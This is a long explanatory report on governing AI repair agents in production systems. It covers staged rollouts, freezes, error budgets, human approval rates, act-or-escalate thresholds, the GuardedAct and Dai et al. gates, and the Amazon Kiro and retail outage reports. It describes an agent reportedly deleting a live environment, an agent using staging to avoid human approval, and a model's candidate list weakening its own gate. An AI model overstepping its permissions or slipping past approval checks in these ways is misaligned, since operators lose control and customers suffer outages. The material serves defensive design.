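Engineers usually release new software to a small share of servers or users first. They watch it for a set time, called the observation period or soak time, and then extend it in stages, for example from 1 per cent to 10, 50 and 100. Unlike a rate limit, a staged release restricts how far a single change can spread before somebody notices a fault.

The service from the first section receives ten million requests in 30 days, or about 13,900 an hour, and has a budget of 10,000 failures for that period. A first stage of 1 per cent handles 139 requests an hour. If a faulty release makes one request in twenty fail, about seven requests fail during an hour in that stage, compared with about 700 if the release runs on every server for an hour.

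Small faults are harder to find this way. Suppose the normal failure rate is 0.1 per cent and a new release doubles it. In a full day, the first stage would have about seven failures instead of three, but an unchanged version would have seven or more by chance about one day in twenty. A 10 per cent stage would have 67 failures in a day instead of 33, which is a clear difference. The first stage therefore catches only serious faults, and the later stages have to last long enough to catch the rest.

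An agent can also make a repair in stages. It could apply a configuration edit to one server, then ten, then 50 and then all 100, with the seven-minute cool-down from the earlier example after each step. The last stage would start after 21 minutes, which is slow for a repair, but a wrong edit would affect only one server for the first seven minutes. Staging can also let an agent avoid human approval. If each server uses one token, an agent with a bucket of five and a new token every two minutes can edit all 100 servers in a little over three hours, although the same edit in one step would have gone to a person for approval. The approval therefore needs to cap the total number of servers one repair can change, as well as its pace.

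Repairs and releases can also interfere with each other. If an agent restarts the servers running a new version, the observation period has to start again, as a cool-down does after any other change. Google takes ongoing deployments into account when it checks the risk of each proposed action.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed observation periods to become a bottleneck as AI tools produce more code. A service that makes one release at a time and observes each for three hours can make eight a day. If its engineers finish 32 changes a day, each release has to include four. Google's solution is "adaptive progressive rollouts", in which automated tests continuously check the health of a release and extend it as soon as the evidence allows.

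This should shorten the wait for services with heavy traffic. A faster test cannot help where data are scarce, because 139 requests an hour contain the same information however quickly a program reads them. It also cannot reveal a memory leak that takes six hours to fill a server's memory. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google must invest in adaptive rollouts, but they give no results.

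### Rolling back past other changes

A rollback is the usual remedy for a bad release and seems suited to advance approval. It is riskier when other changes have followed the release, because returning to the last good version also removes those changes, including any bug fixes or security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change).

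The risk that a rollback will remove an essential fix grows with the pace of change. Suppose engineers release one change an hour, one change in 50 is an essential fix, and a fault takes six hours to find. By then six changes have followed the faulty one, and a rollback has an 11 per cent chance of removing an essential fix. If the pace quadruples, 24 changes have followed and the chance rises to 38 per cent.

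Google's engineers propose two alternatives. The first is a feature flag, a setting that switches off one part of the code and leaves the rest running. It acts quickly, but it works only if somebody built the switch beforehand, and flipping it is itself a configuration change that usually reaches every server at once. The second is to "fix forward", where an AI system writes and deploys a patch for the fault without undoing anything.

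A patch written during an incident is far from a standard change, because nobody has seen it work before. A person should approve it, and it should go through at least one small release stage. A rollback can stay on the agent's approved list with a condition, for example that no other change has followed the suspect release. The gateway can check this in the release history.

### Change freezes

A change freeze is a period in which a company allows only exceptional changes. Online shops often have one during the sales in late November, when an outage costs the most and many engineers are busy.

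Freeze policies usually don't cover repair agents, so the operator has to decide what an agent may still do. Blocking all its changes would prevent it from repairing anything in the busiest week of the year, but if repairs are exempt, a program may be making most of the changes to production when mistakes do the most damage. As a compromise, the operator can let the agent restart single servers and restore capacity, and require approval for everything else. The gateway should enforce the freeze dates along with the other limits.

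Changes also pile up during a freeze. If engineers normally release ten a day, a two-week freeze leaves 140 waiting. Releasing them all in the first two days would mean 70 a day, and the agent would have to search seven times as many changes as usual for the cause of each fault. A rate limit on releases after the freeze avoids this but makes the changes wait longer to be released.

### The error budget as a brake

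An error budget policy restricts future changes based on past failures. The example policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) halts all changes and releases except urgent fixes and security patches once a service has exceeded its error budget for the preceding four weeks. The halt lasts until the service meets its target again.

With the budget of 10,000 failures in 30 days, suppose an outage on day 1 causes 6,000 failed requests and an agent's wrong repair on day 12 causes another 4,500. The service is now 500 failures over budget. If nothing else fails, the halt lasts until day 31, when the first outage drops out of the 30-day window and the total falls to 4,500.

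The budget is a slow control. A fault that makes 5 per cent of requests fail takes more than 14 hours to use up a budget of 10,000 failures, and a remediation loop could do great harm in that time. The circuit breaker is meant to stop the loop. The budget responds when a service fails a little too often for weeks, which a breaker can miss.

Halting repairs along with releases would be a mistake, because an unrepaired service would go further over its error budget. Google assesses the risk of every action an agent proposes, based partly on the state of the error budget, active incidents and the time of day. An almost empty budget can therefore make a risky repair more likely to go to a person, while routine repairs continue. An operator could also reserve part of the budget for failures that the agent causes. With a reserve of 2,000 failures, the agent would have lost its right to act without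 approval after the repair on day 12, even if the service as a whole had been well within its target.

The table shows how one operator might combine these rules. The rate limits, the capacity floor and the circuit breaker apply in every case.

| Request | Ordinary day | During a freeze | Error budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one web server | Agent acts | Agent acts | Agent acts |
| Roll back the latest release | Agent acts | Person approves | Person approves |
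| Edit a shared configuration file | Person approves, in stages | Person approves, in stages | Person approves, in stages |
| Release a new feature | Staged release | Refused | Refused |

### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, was down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". (SoylentNews reposted a later article in which the newspaper repeats this account.)

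Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. A role (a set of permissions) was wrongly configured, and the company says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It describes the event as extremely limited and says no customer enquired about it. In its statement, Amazon does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

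The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have decided to delete the environment and excess permissions could have allowed it to. Amazon is right that the permissions are the part an operator can fix with certainty. But an engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment to solve a smaller problem, so using an AI agent may have mattered as well. Under a list of approved actions, a person would have had to approve the deletion, whether an engineer or an agent requested it.

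The sides also disagree about a second incident. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the Financial Times claimed that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two AWS outages. Amazon called the claim of a second event that affected AWS "entirely false". In the later article, the Financial Times quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published.

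Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that these reviews need the people Amazon had been laying off.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, customers saw wrong delivery times during one on 2 March, which reportedly led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Another on 5 March lasted nearly six hours and reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment.

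#### The 90-day reset

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, discussed the outages with staff on 10 March. Internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payment. Business Insider reported that two people had to review each change to these systems. Engineers also had to document their changes in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks.

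Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes him describing the measures as temporary and promising more durable safeguards, "both deterministic and agentic". The reset resembles a partial freeze. Engineers can still make changes, but each takes more work, so they make fewer and drop the least important.

#### AI's part in the outages

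The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that, according to the newspaper, the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from the document before the meeting.

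Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

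This denial and the reports of the reset can both be true, because the reset applied to certain systems regardless of who or what wrote the change, while the denial concerns a rule for users of AI. The direct conflict is over senior approval of AI-assisted changes, which the Financial Times reports and Amazon denies. The briefing note suggests that at least some managers saw AI as part of a pattern. But it was written before the review, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than the review's findings, which Amazon has published only in summary.

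Even if Amazon's account is right, the case matters for repair agents, because an agent that reads an outdated wiki can reach the same wrong conclusion as the engineer and act on it sooner. A second reviewer helps only if they check the advice against another source.

#### After the 90 days

If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have published an account of how it ended, so it is unclear whether incidents became rarer or the extra reviews became permanent.

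Pressure for more changes continued throughout. In late April, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarised an internal document that Business Insider had obtained. According to the document, the retail division wanted 80 per cent of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices and expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold within the year. Amazon could add review for 335 critical systems while work sped up elsewhere, but the same reviewers may have had to handle both.

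By the autumn, Amazon's public message was about adoption. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to engineers, says that AI will be at the centre of software engineering. It concedes that counts of code changes and AI usage are "deeply flawed" measures that can do harm as targets, but maintains that they correlate well with results. In December an AWS speaker claimed a median fourfold improvement among teams that had changed their working habits, citing a study based on how often their code reached customers. He gave no further details, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. Release frequency does not show how many releases caused incidents, which the reset was meant to reduce.

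### How well approval by people works

Amazon responded to both episodes by adding more human review. Review has less evidence behind it as a way to prevent failures than its popularity suggests, and the evidence varies with who does the reviewing.

DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that teams which needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service. Their changes failed no less often than those of other teams. *Accelerate* recommends review by a colleague within the team, combined with automated tests. The data come from surveys and show only correlations. Companies with fragile systems may set up boards because of past outages, which would make the boards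 look worse than they are.

For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority analysed records of around a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved more than 90 per cent of the changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The regulator questioned whether the boards were an effective control. It also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

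People approve the requests of AI agents at a similar rate. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced some approval with watching. These figures come from programmers at their own computers, and an engineer asked to drain a site during an outage may be more careful or more hurried.

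Both careful and careless reviewers can have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and reviewers reject 70, an approval rate of 93 per cent. Reviewers who reject at random would stop three or four of the harmful requests, while expert reviewers would stop all 50 and reject 20 good ones by mistake. An operator can tell the difference by occasionally sending reviewers a request that it knows to be wrong, with the gateway set to block the request if they approve it.

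Volume makes careful review harder. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 24 changes needs four hours a day. With four times as many changes, the reviewer needs 16 hours or has to cut each review to two and a half minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue on these grounds that line-by-line review cannot keep up with a four- to tenfold increase in code, and that attempting it leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. They offer no measurements of this, but a shortage of review time is hard to avoid unless companies add reviewers as fast as their code output grows.

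Under one proposal, engineers review designs, intentions and policies before an AI system writes the code. A separate AI agent, isolated from the one that wrote the code, defines the tests, so that the code and the tests are less likely to share a mistake. The equivalent for repairs is to carefully review the list of standard changes and their limits instead of every restart. This uses people's attention better, but a mistake can do more harm. Wrongly approving one restart harms one server, whereas approving a capacity floor that is too low exposes the pool to every later repair. The operator can reduce this danger by having a new policy only report what it would have allowed at first, much as Slack did with its breakers.

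### The EU's rules for financial firms

Financial firms in the European Union have a legal duty to manage changes under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025. (The act is also called DORA but is unrelated to the research programme.) Article 9 requires firms to have documented policies for changes to software, hardware and security settings, based on a risk assessment. Firms must ensure that all changes are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner", and the appropriate level of management must approve the change management process.

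Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires firms to have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that fails. Firms must have adequate safeguards for emergency changes, and must document, reassess and approve those changes afterwards. Those who approve changes must be independent of those who request and carry them out.

Neither text mentions AI agents or states whether one advance approval can cover thousands of automated restarts. The requirement to base controls on risk could allow this, provided the firm assesses and tests the procedure and records each use. The independence rule is harder to reconcile with an agent that plans a repair, decides it is safe and carries it out. A firm would more easily meet that rule if one team ran the agent and another set the approved list and operated the gateway.

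## Setting the thresholds when speed and safety conflict

Every limit, breaker and pause lengthens some outages to prevent others. How strict to make them depends on how much time the agent saves when it is right, how much harm it does when it is wrong, and how often each happens.

### A rule for acting or waiting

Suppose a correct repair by the agent saves D minutes of outage compared with leaving the repair to an engineer, a wrong one adds H minutes, and the agent is right with probability p. Acting at once then saves p·D − (1 − p)·H minutes on average, which is more than zero only when

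p > H / (D + H)

With D = 20, a restart that adds five minutes if it is wrong is worth trying at any p above 0.20. A failover, which moves a service to its standby system, can take hours to reverse. If a wrong failover adds 240 minutes, p has to exceed 0.92 for the failover to be worth trying.

The operator can also make the agent pause so that a person or a program can check the plan. A pause of w minutes that catches a share c of the wrong repairs prevents (1 − p)·c·H minutes of harm on average, and it delays the correct repairs by p·w. It is better than acting at once when

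(1 − p)·c·H > p·w

The table applies both formulas to an agent that is right nine times in ten and a check that catches half of the agent's errors, again with D = 20.

| A wrong repair adds | p needed to act at once | Average saving from acting at once | Longest pause that beats acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.20 | 17.5 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 0.50 | 16 minutes | about 1 minute |
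| 60 minutes | 0.75 | 12 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 0.92 | −6 minutes | about 13 minutes |

No person can review a restart in 17 seconds, so the operator does better to let the agent restart the server and verify the result afterwards. For the failover, acting at once loses six minutes on average compared with leaving it to an engineer. Pausing for up to 13 minutes to check first is better than acting at once, but a ten-minute pause still loses three minutes compared with the engineer, while a five-minute pause gains a minute and a half. The agent should attempt the failover only if the check takes less than about seven minutes.

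### What the rule leaves out

D depends on how soon an engineer could do the work. If the engineer is asleep and D rises from 20 to 60 minutes, the threshold for the failover falls from 0.92 to 0.80, although the agent has not improved.

The rule also counts every minute equally, regardless of how many users are affected. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of users, a correct repair would end it 20 minutes sooner, and a wrong repair would interrupt everyone for five minutes. Weighted by the share of users affected, a correct repair saves 0.2 minutes and a wrong one adds 5, so p has to exceed 0.96. Without the weighting, the threshold would be 0.20.

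H is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst case is. If 99 out of 100 wrong failovers do no harm and the other causes an outage of 24,000 minutes, H is 240, the same as if each had caused a four-hour outage. For most companies, a single outage of more than 16 days would be worse than a hundred outages of four hours. The rule therefore has to work within fixed limits, such as a capacity floor, rather than replace them. It also doesn't cover permanent data loss, which can't be measured in minutes.

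The same command can also have very different values of H. In the earlier example of 100 servers, removing the first risks almost nothing, but removing the eighteenth starts the collapse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, reports that a failover is generally low-risk for front-end servers that store nothing, while changing which copy of a database leads the others can disrupt the order of records or lose some of them. An operator therefore needs a value of H for each action on each kind of service, and has to recalculate it as spare capacity shrinks.

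### How likely the agent is to be right

The hardest number to obtain is p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the cost of asking a person with the cost of a wrong decision. They prove that if the agent's estimate of p is accurate, the cheapest policy is to ask whenever p is below

1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

This is the same rule in other terms. Compared with a correct repair, asking adds D minutes and a wrong repair adds D + H, so the threshold is 1 − D/(D + H), which equals H/(D + H). The paper also proves that a consistent bias in the estimate, in either direction, raises the expected loss.

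DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act or ask a person. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked. In 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition, the implied accuracy was higher than the true accuracy. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated, with an implied accuracy of 80 per cent against a true 78, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

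The models were mostly small, stronger ones have since appeared, and none of the tasks was a repair, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's repair agents. But even moderate overconfidence lengthens outages considerably when H is large. If an agent reports p = 0.95 for a failover but is right only 85 per cent of the time, the rule allows the failover, and each attempt adds 19 minutes to the outage on average.

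Telling a model what errors cost can help. GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option in 65 per cent of cases at first, and in 87 per cent after the researchers gave it the ratio of costs and let it reason for longer. In both conditions they also told it how accurate a prediction from the available data would be, which nobody can tell a repair agent at the start of an incident.

A better source for p is a record of reviewed decisions for each type of action, but building one takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent gets more than 92.3 per cent of its failovers right, an operator needs to see 38 correct ones in a row. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when agents may act unattended, counts approvals this way and starts again from zero after any rejection. The expected number of approvals needed to reach a run of N is

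(1 − pᴺ) / ((1 − p)·pᴺ)

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time needs about 46 reviewed failovers, on average, to get 38 right in a row. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time is also good enough to qualify, but it needs about 120. A team that fails over five times a month would have to review the first agent's failovers for about nine months and the second's for about two years.

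In the paper's examples, an agent needs 202 approvals before it may change documentation unattended and 965 before it may change business logic. The paper concedes that several hundred approvals are plausible only for frequent, low-consequence actions. It excludes irreversible actions, because a good record does not make a deletion recoverable.

### GuardedAct

A gate can estimate how much damage a repair would do and how easily somebody could undo it, instead of estimating p. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a gate, called GuardedAct.

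#### How it scores a repair

A language model receives a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. It proposes several repairs from a list of five types. GuardedAct then tries each repair in a simplified simulation of the system. The simulation replays the last five minutes of measurements and runs for 60 simulated seconds.

The simulation covers every service within three links of the target. A service counts as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50 per cent longer than before or its error rate is more than five points higher. GuardedAct takes the share of time each service spends degraded, weights it by the service's traffic, and adds up the results to get a blast radius B. The score that decides the matter is the rollback confidence:

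RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs for the incident. Cai and colleagues used 30 labelled recoveries to set a fixed reversibility r for each type of repair: 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for a drain and 0.10 for a restart. If RC is at least 0.6, the agent acts. Otherwise a person reviews the repair.

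#### What it achieved

Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test application with 30 pods, and compared GuardedAct with three alternatives. Collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Average time to recover | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
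| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The list of permitted repairs alone cut damage from 25.6 to 14.2 per cent, more than half of the total reduction. The simulation and the gate account for the other nine points. An operator who cannot build a simulation can still benefit from the list.

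The recovery times are hard to reconcile with the 35 per cent of actions that went to people. GuardedAct took about nine seconds longer than the version without a simulation, and the simulation accounts for eight of them, which leaves almost no time for anyone to read a request. The paper does not describe who reviewed the actions or how quickly. If each review in production took ten minutes, the average repair would take about three and a half minutes longer, so the gate would delay recovery much more than the reported times suggest.

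The researchers also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | Recovered | Harm rate | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | below 4% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 82% | below 4% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 65% | below 2% | 80% |

The paper recommends a setting between 0.55 and 0.70. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 prevents at most a few more cases of harm, but lowers recovery by 17 points and sends another 30 per cent of all actions to people. The paper does not define the harm rate, which does not quite match the 5.2 per cent collateral damage at the default setting of 0.6.

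#### Problems with the formula

A configuration rollback always passes the default threshold because, with r at 0.90, its score cannot fall below 0.90, however much damage the simulation predicts. But a rollback can also remove later security patches.

A repair's score also depends on the other repairs proposed with it. Suppose the model proposes two restarts, each with a blast radius of 2. Both score 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1 and go to a person. If the model adds a drain with a blast radius of 10, each restart scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and goes ahead, although nothing about the restarts has changed. Because the model writes the list of candidates, it can accidentally weaken the check on its own repairs. When every candidate is harmless, the one with the largest blast radius still counts as a maximum risk, so it can be sent to a person unnecessarily. Dividing each blast radius by a fixed maximum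 that the operator chooses would remove both errors.

Two of Cai and colleagues' results seem to contradict each other. When they removed the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 points, which they attribute to high-risk repairs going ahead. But when they loosened the gate to 0.30, recovery rose to 94 per cent. At that setting the gate stopped only 5 per cent of actions, and letting those through as well could hardly have caused so large a fall. Either the version without a gate differed in some other way, or one of the two measurements is wrong. The finding that a list and a simulation reduce damage is plausible, but these results don't justify copying the threshold of 0.6.

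### A separate limit for each risk

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a repair's blast radius, its reversibility and the uncertainty about its result. The system rejects the repair if any one of the three is past its limit, rather than combining them into one score. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70 per cent chance of success, so a threshold on that chance alone would treat them alike. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has 0.10 and 0.98.

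In a test application with 41 services, a language model without a gate made repairs that failed or made things worse in 21.4 per cent of cases. The full system reduced this to 11.2 per cent and sent 36.5 per cent of decisions to people. A version with a fixed threshold for asking people sent them 43.8 per cent of decisions, but its rate of failed or harmful repairs was higher, at 12.4 per cent. The differences between these two versions are small, but they suggest that which cases go to a person matters as well as how many.

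The adaptive version takes into account how busy the engineers on duty are, and acts more readily when they have no time. This is consistent with the rule, because a longer wait for a person raises D. But engineers are busiest during large incidents, when H is also likely to be higher, so the system should learn how both D and H change with workload.

Dai and colleagues had set a budget of 10 per cent for false repairs, so the system slightly exceeded it. They acknowledge that the budget is not a formal guarantee, because nobody can verify that past incidents cover the situations the agent will meet. The past incidents they used were also generated by a program that imitated an imperfect operator. As with STRATUS, both sets of results come from small test systems with faults the researchers chose.

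### Speed and accuracy in production

Google has the clearest measurements of time saved. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Incident Hypothesis, which suggests a likely cause to the engineer, cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent. They measured this with a controlled comparison, which few operators have enough incidents to run. Investigation Dashboards, which collect the relevant evidence on one screen, cut the average mitigation time by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support.

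Both tools help a person investigate, so neither figure measures what happens when AI Operator makes a change without approval. The savings may weaken the case for removing approval, because they make the engineer faster. Suppose an engineer needs 45 minutes to end an outage and an agent needs 25, so D is 20. If better tools cut the engineer's time by 10 per cent, D falls to 15.5 and the threshold for the failover rises to 0.94. A 44 per cent cut would make the engineer about as fast as the agent. The agent would also benefit from faster investigation, so the gap would not really close, but an operator should compare the agent with a well-equipped engineer.

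*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a paper on network operations, makes the boldest claim about repair without human approval. Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, writes that agents at a major cloud provider resolve more than 90 per cent of incidents in "well-understood failure modes" without a person, and in minutes instead of hours. The agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and none of these affected customers.

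The paper does not report the number of incidents, list the failure modes or compare the agents with engineers on the same faults. Its error figure covers only unnecessary repairs and leaves out wrong repairs of real faults, which must be counted to estimate p in the rule. The operator also chose which categories the agents could handle, presumably the ones they handled well. The claim is credible for routine faults, but the paper gives little evidence about other faults.

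The start-up ResolveAI tested its model SRE-1 on 49 hard incidents from live systems. According to the company's announcement, carried by Business News This Week in November, the model found the right cause in 38.8 per cent of single attempts, up from 6.9 per cent before training. Five attempts combined matched the best general model the company had tested. If p were 0.388 and D were 20, the rule would allow only repairs that add less than about 13 minutes when they are wrong. That includes the restart in the table above and excludes the failover. The value of p for the repair could be lower still, because a model can find the right cause and choose the wrong repair.

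The same announcement says that ResolveAI's full product handles up to 80 per cent of alerts without calling an engineer. The two figures do not conflict, because most alerts are not hard incidents and many need no repair. But 80 per cent is the best result, and the company measured everything itself. VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems* reports that the company's chief executive, Spiros Xanthos, had conceded that an earlier accuracy claim came from internal tests and not an outside audit.

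A month before, Cognition had reported that its coding agent Devin found and fixed all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark that breaks live test systems (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Devin Oncall*). With so few faults, an agent could get a perfect score and still have a true success rate as low as 84 per cent, which is too low for the failover. Rachleff and colleagues also say that real production is harder, with old systems and far more data to search. ResolveAI's 38.8 per cent gives some idea of how much harder, although it comes from a different agent and a different test.

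Many engineers would reject all of these agents. The Next Platform's *SREs To AI Agents* (2026) reports an April survey of 696 people, run with the vendor NeuBird, in which 59 per cent wanted near-perfect accuracy before adopting such tools. About three in ten would accept 80 per cent accuracy, and only 8 per cent had AI for operations in production. A single accuracy standard makes little sense under the rule, because 80 per cent is far more than a restart needs but far too little for a failover.

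### The case for wider autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy point first to the volume of work. Xanthos says that no engineering team can keep up with the code and patches now reaching production, and that accurate, fast and cheap agents are "the only answer". Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to hold operations costs steady as the amount of code multiplies. They would give agents the routine incidents, such as local capacity shortages, and leave the new and systemic ones to engineers.

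The second argument is speed. Malik notes that network faults can cascade within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to investigate and repair them. People also differ in experience and get tired, and senior engineers' knowledge leaves with them unless somebody writes it down. An agent that follows a tested playbook handles incidents consistently.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues also answer the worry that engineers will lose their skills. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when manual work no longer scales. In their view, engineers should design the limits, check the data used to test the agents, and govern what the agents do.

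These arguments are strongest for repairs with a small H. If a restart is worth trying at p = 0.20, requiring an engineer to approve it at three in the morning needlessly wakes them and prolongs the outage. The arguments are weaker for repairs with a large H, because more incidents leave fewer engineers available but don't make the agent's failovers more accurate.

### The case for human judgement

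Alex Palcuie uses Claude in his work keeping Anthropic's Claude models running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he answers "It's a no" when asked whether Claude can fix its own incidents. He cites his own team as evidence, arguing that Anthropic would not be hiring reliability engineers if the model could replace them.

Palcuie still calls the model "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve he asked Claude about a rise in server errors, and it traced them to requests with exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending these requests, and that somebody had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report and missed the fraud.

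His objection concerns the next step, working out what the evidence means. Claude's servers cache the intermediate results of each conversation. When the cache breaks, they have to process whole conversations again, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time Claude is shown a graph of these requests, it answers that traffic has grown and the service needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected this explanation six or seven times, but a new colleague would probably believe it. Palcuie can write this case into Claude's instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the other 99 cases.

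He also worries that engineers will learn less. Junior engineers learn on easy incidents, so if the agent handles those, they meet their first hard one without practice. Senior engineers may lose the incentive to prevent faults that no longer wake them. If engineers become slower as a result, D rises, and the threshold for letting the agent act falls even though the agent is no better. An operator who updates D without asking why it has grown could give the agent more and more authority.

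Palcuie and the supporters of autonomy agree about small, reversible repairs. He hopes models will take over the obvious rollbacks, and he would try an easy rollback to see whether the errors fall. Papapanagiotou and colleagues keep human approval for critical operations. The dispute is over hard incidents, and whether engineers who no longer handle the easy ones can still manage the hard ones.

Palcuie was speaking at a conference in March 2026, and he expects later models to do better. They have improved, but the weakness he described remains. In October, Rachleff and colleagues wrote that agents still stop at the first plausible cause. Cognition, a vendor with little reason to invent the problem, runs a second agent to catch such errors, including correlation mistaken for cause.

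Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing software fail. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It then usually proposes a code change, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent, acting under its creator's permissions, can turn new features up or down in stages. These systems serve Anthropic's own engineers, so a mistake there does less harm than one in the service that customers use.

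### Testing thresholds before they apply

An operator can estimate p by replaying past incidents. The agent receives the measurements available at the time, and a program compares the agent's answer with the repair that worked. Google does this every night on a changing set of recent incidents. It grades each reference answer bronze if a program guessed it, silver if a program calibrated it against checked cases, and gold if an expert confirmed it. To collect more gold answers, Google asks engineers to accept or correct a suggested description of the repair as they close each incident. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a similar test set with hundreds of its own teams.

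Replay data must end at the moment of the alert, as ResolveAI's did in training, or the agent can read the answer in later messages. The operator also has to save the data promptly, because much of it expires within weeks. Even a perfect replay cannot measure H, because it shows when the agent chose a different repair from the engineer but not what the agent's repair would have done.

The next step is to run the agent on live incidents without letting it act. ResolveAI's product can record the decision it would have made while engineers handle the alert as usual. It then takes over only the types of alert on which its record is good enough. An engineer at Salesforce says the product closed more than 70 per cent of his team's alerts in the first weeks of such a trial.

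Limits need the same kind of trial. Suppose an operator is considering a cap of three restarts an hour per service. In a month with 400 restarts, the gateway might record 12 that the cap would have refused, and engineers could check how many of those were necessary. If 11 were, the cap is too strict. A trial also lets operators set a breaker's threshold without relying on an average success rate.

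The only way to see what a wrong repair does is fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose in a test copy. *SREGym* (2026), the larger benchmark behind the one Cognition used, has 90 problems and includes background noise, several faults at once and metastable failures. Agents' success rates in its tests differed by up to 40 per cent between kinds of failure, so an agent's overall score can be a poor guide to p for any one kind.

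Operators can also inject faults to test the controls. In the 100-server example, they could overload a test pool until good servers fail their health checks, send 30 removal requests from a program simulating an agent, and check whether the capacity floor blocks the eighteenth. They could also cut off the monitoring data and check that the breaker opens.

The stop button needs drills for the same reason. If an agent makes a change every ten seconds and the stop takes two minutes to reach every gateway, 12 more changes get through. A drill should measure this delay, confirm that no other program restarts the agent, and have engineers continue the repair by hand. The manual work also gives them some of the practice Palcuie fears they will lose.

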